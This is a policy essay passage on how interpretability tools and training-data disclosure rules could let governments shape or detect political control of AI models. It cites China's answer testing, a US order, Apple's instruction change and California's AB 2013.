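
A government that can trace a model's political views to their source can also order that source removed. A regulator with a reliable probe for a model's attitudes to immigration could require developers to keep the probe's reading within limits, and it could use attribution scores to decide which newspapers to exclude from training data.

Governments can control what models say without tracing how they come to say it. China tests models' answers, and a developer can pass by training its model to refuse. The American order, which names DEI as an example of dogma and gives no right-wing example, can influence vendors through their contracts without anyone examining a network. Better tracing would make such control more precise, which is a drawback, but also easier to detect.

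Faddoul defends transparency rules against the charge of censorship by arguing that without them, nobody can know whom a system censors or who influenced it. One of his examples is Apple, which he says changed its AI training instructions after Trump's second inauguration to avoid calling the president's supporters "radical" or "extreme". The timing doesn't show that anyone in government asked for the change. If there were a public, dated record of the instructions, outsiders could at least compare the change with what officials were demanding at the time.

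California's attorney general defends AB 2013, the state's data disclosure law, as a rule about "important factual information" for consumers, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Dataset sources and collection dates fit that description, but a requirement to publish the data's political lean would not fit it well, because the government would first have to define left, right and neutral, and the definition could change after an election.

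Who receives the information also matters. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California's law on the ground that technology companies are gatekeepers of information about their own systems. A rule that sends the records only to a ministry or purchasing agency adds a second gatekeeper with political interests of its own. If the public can read the same records, a ministry that orders a newspaper removed from a corpus has to expect someone to notice the omission.
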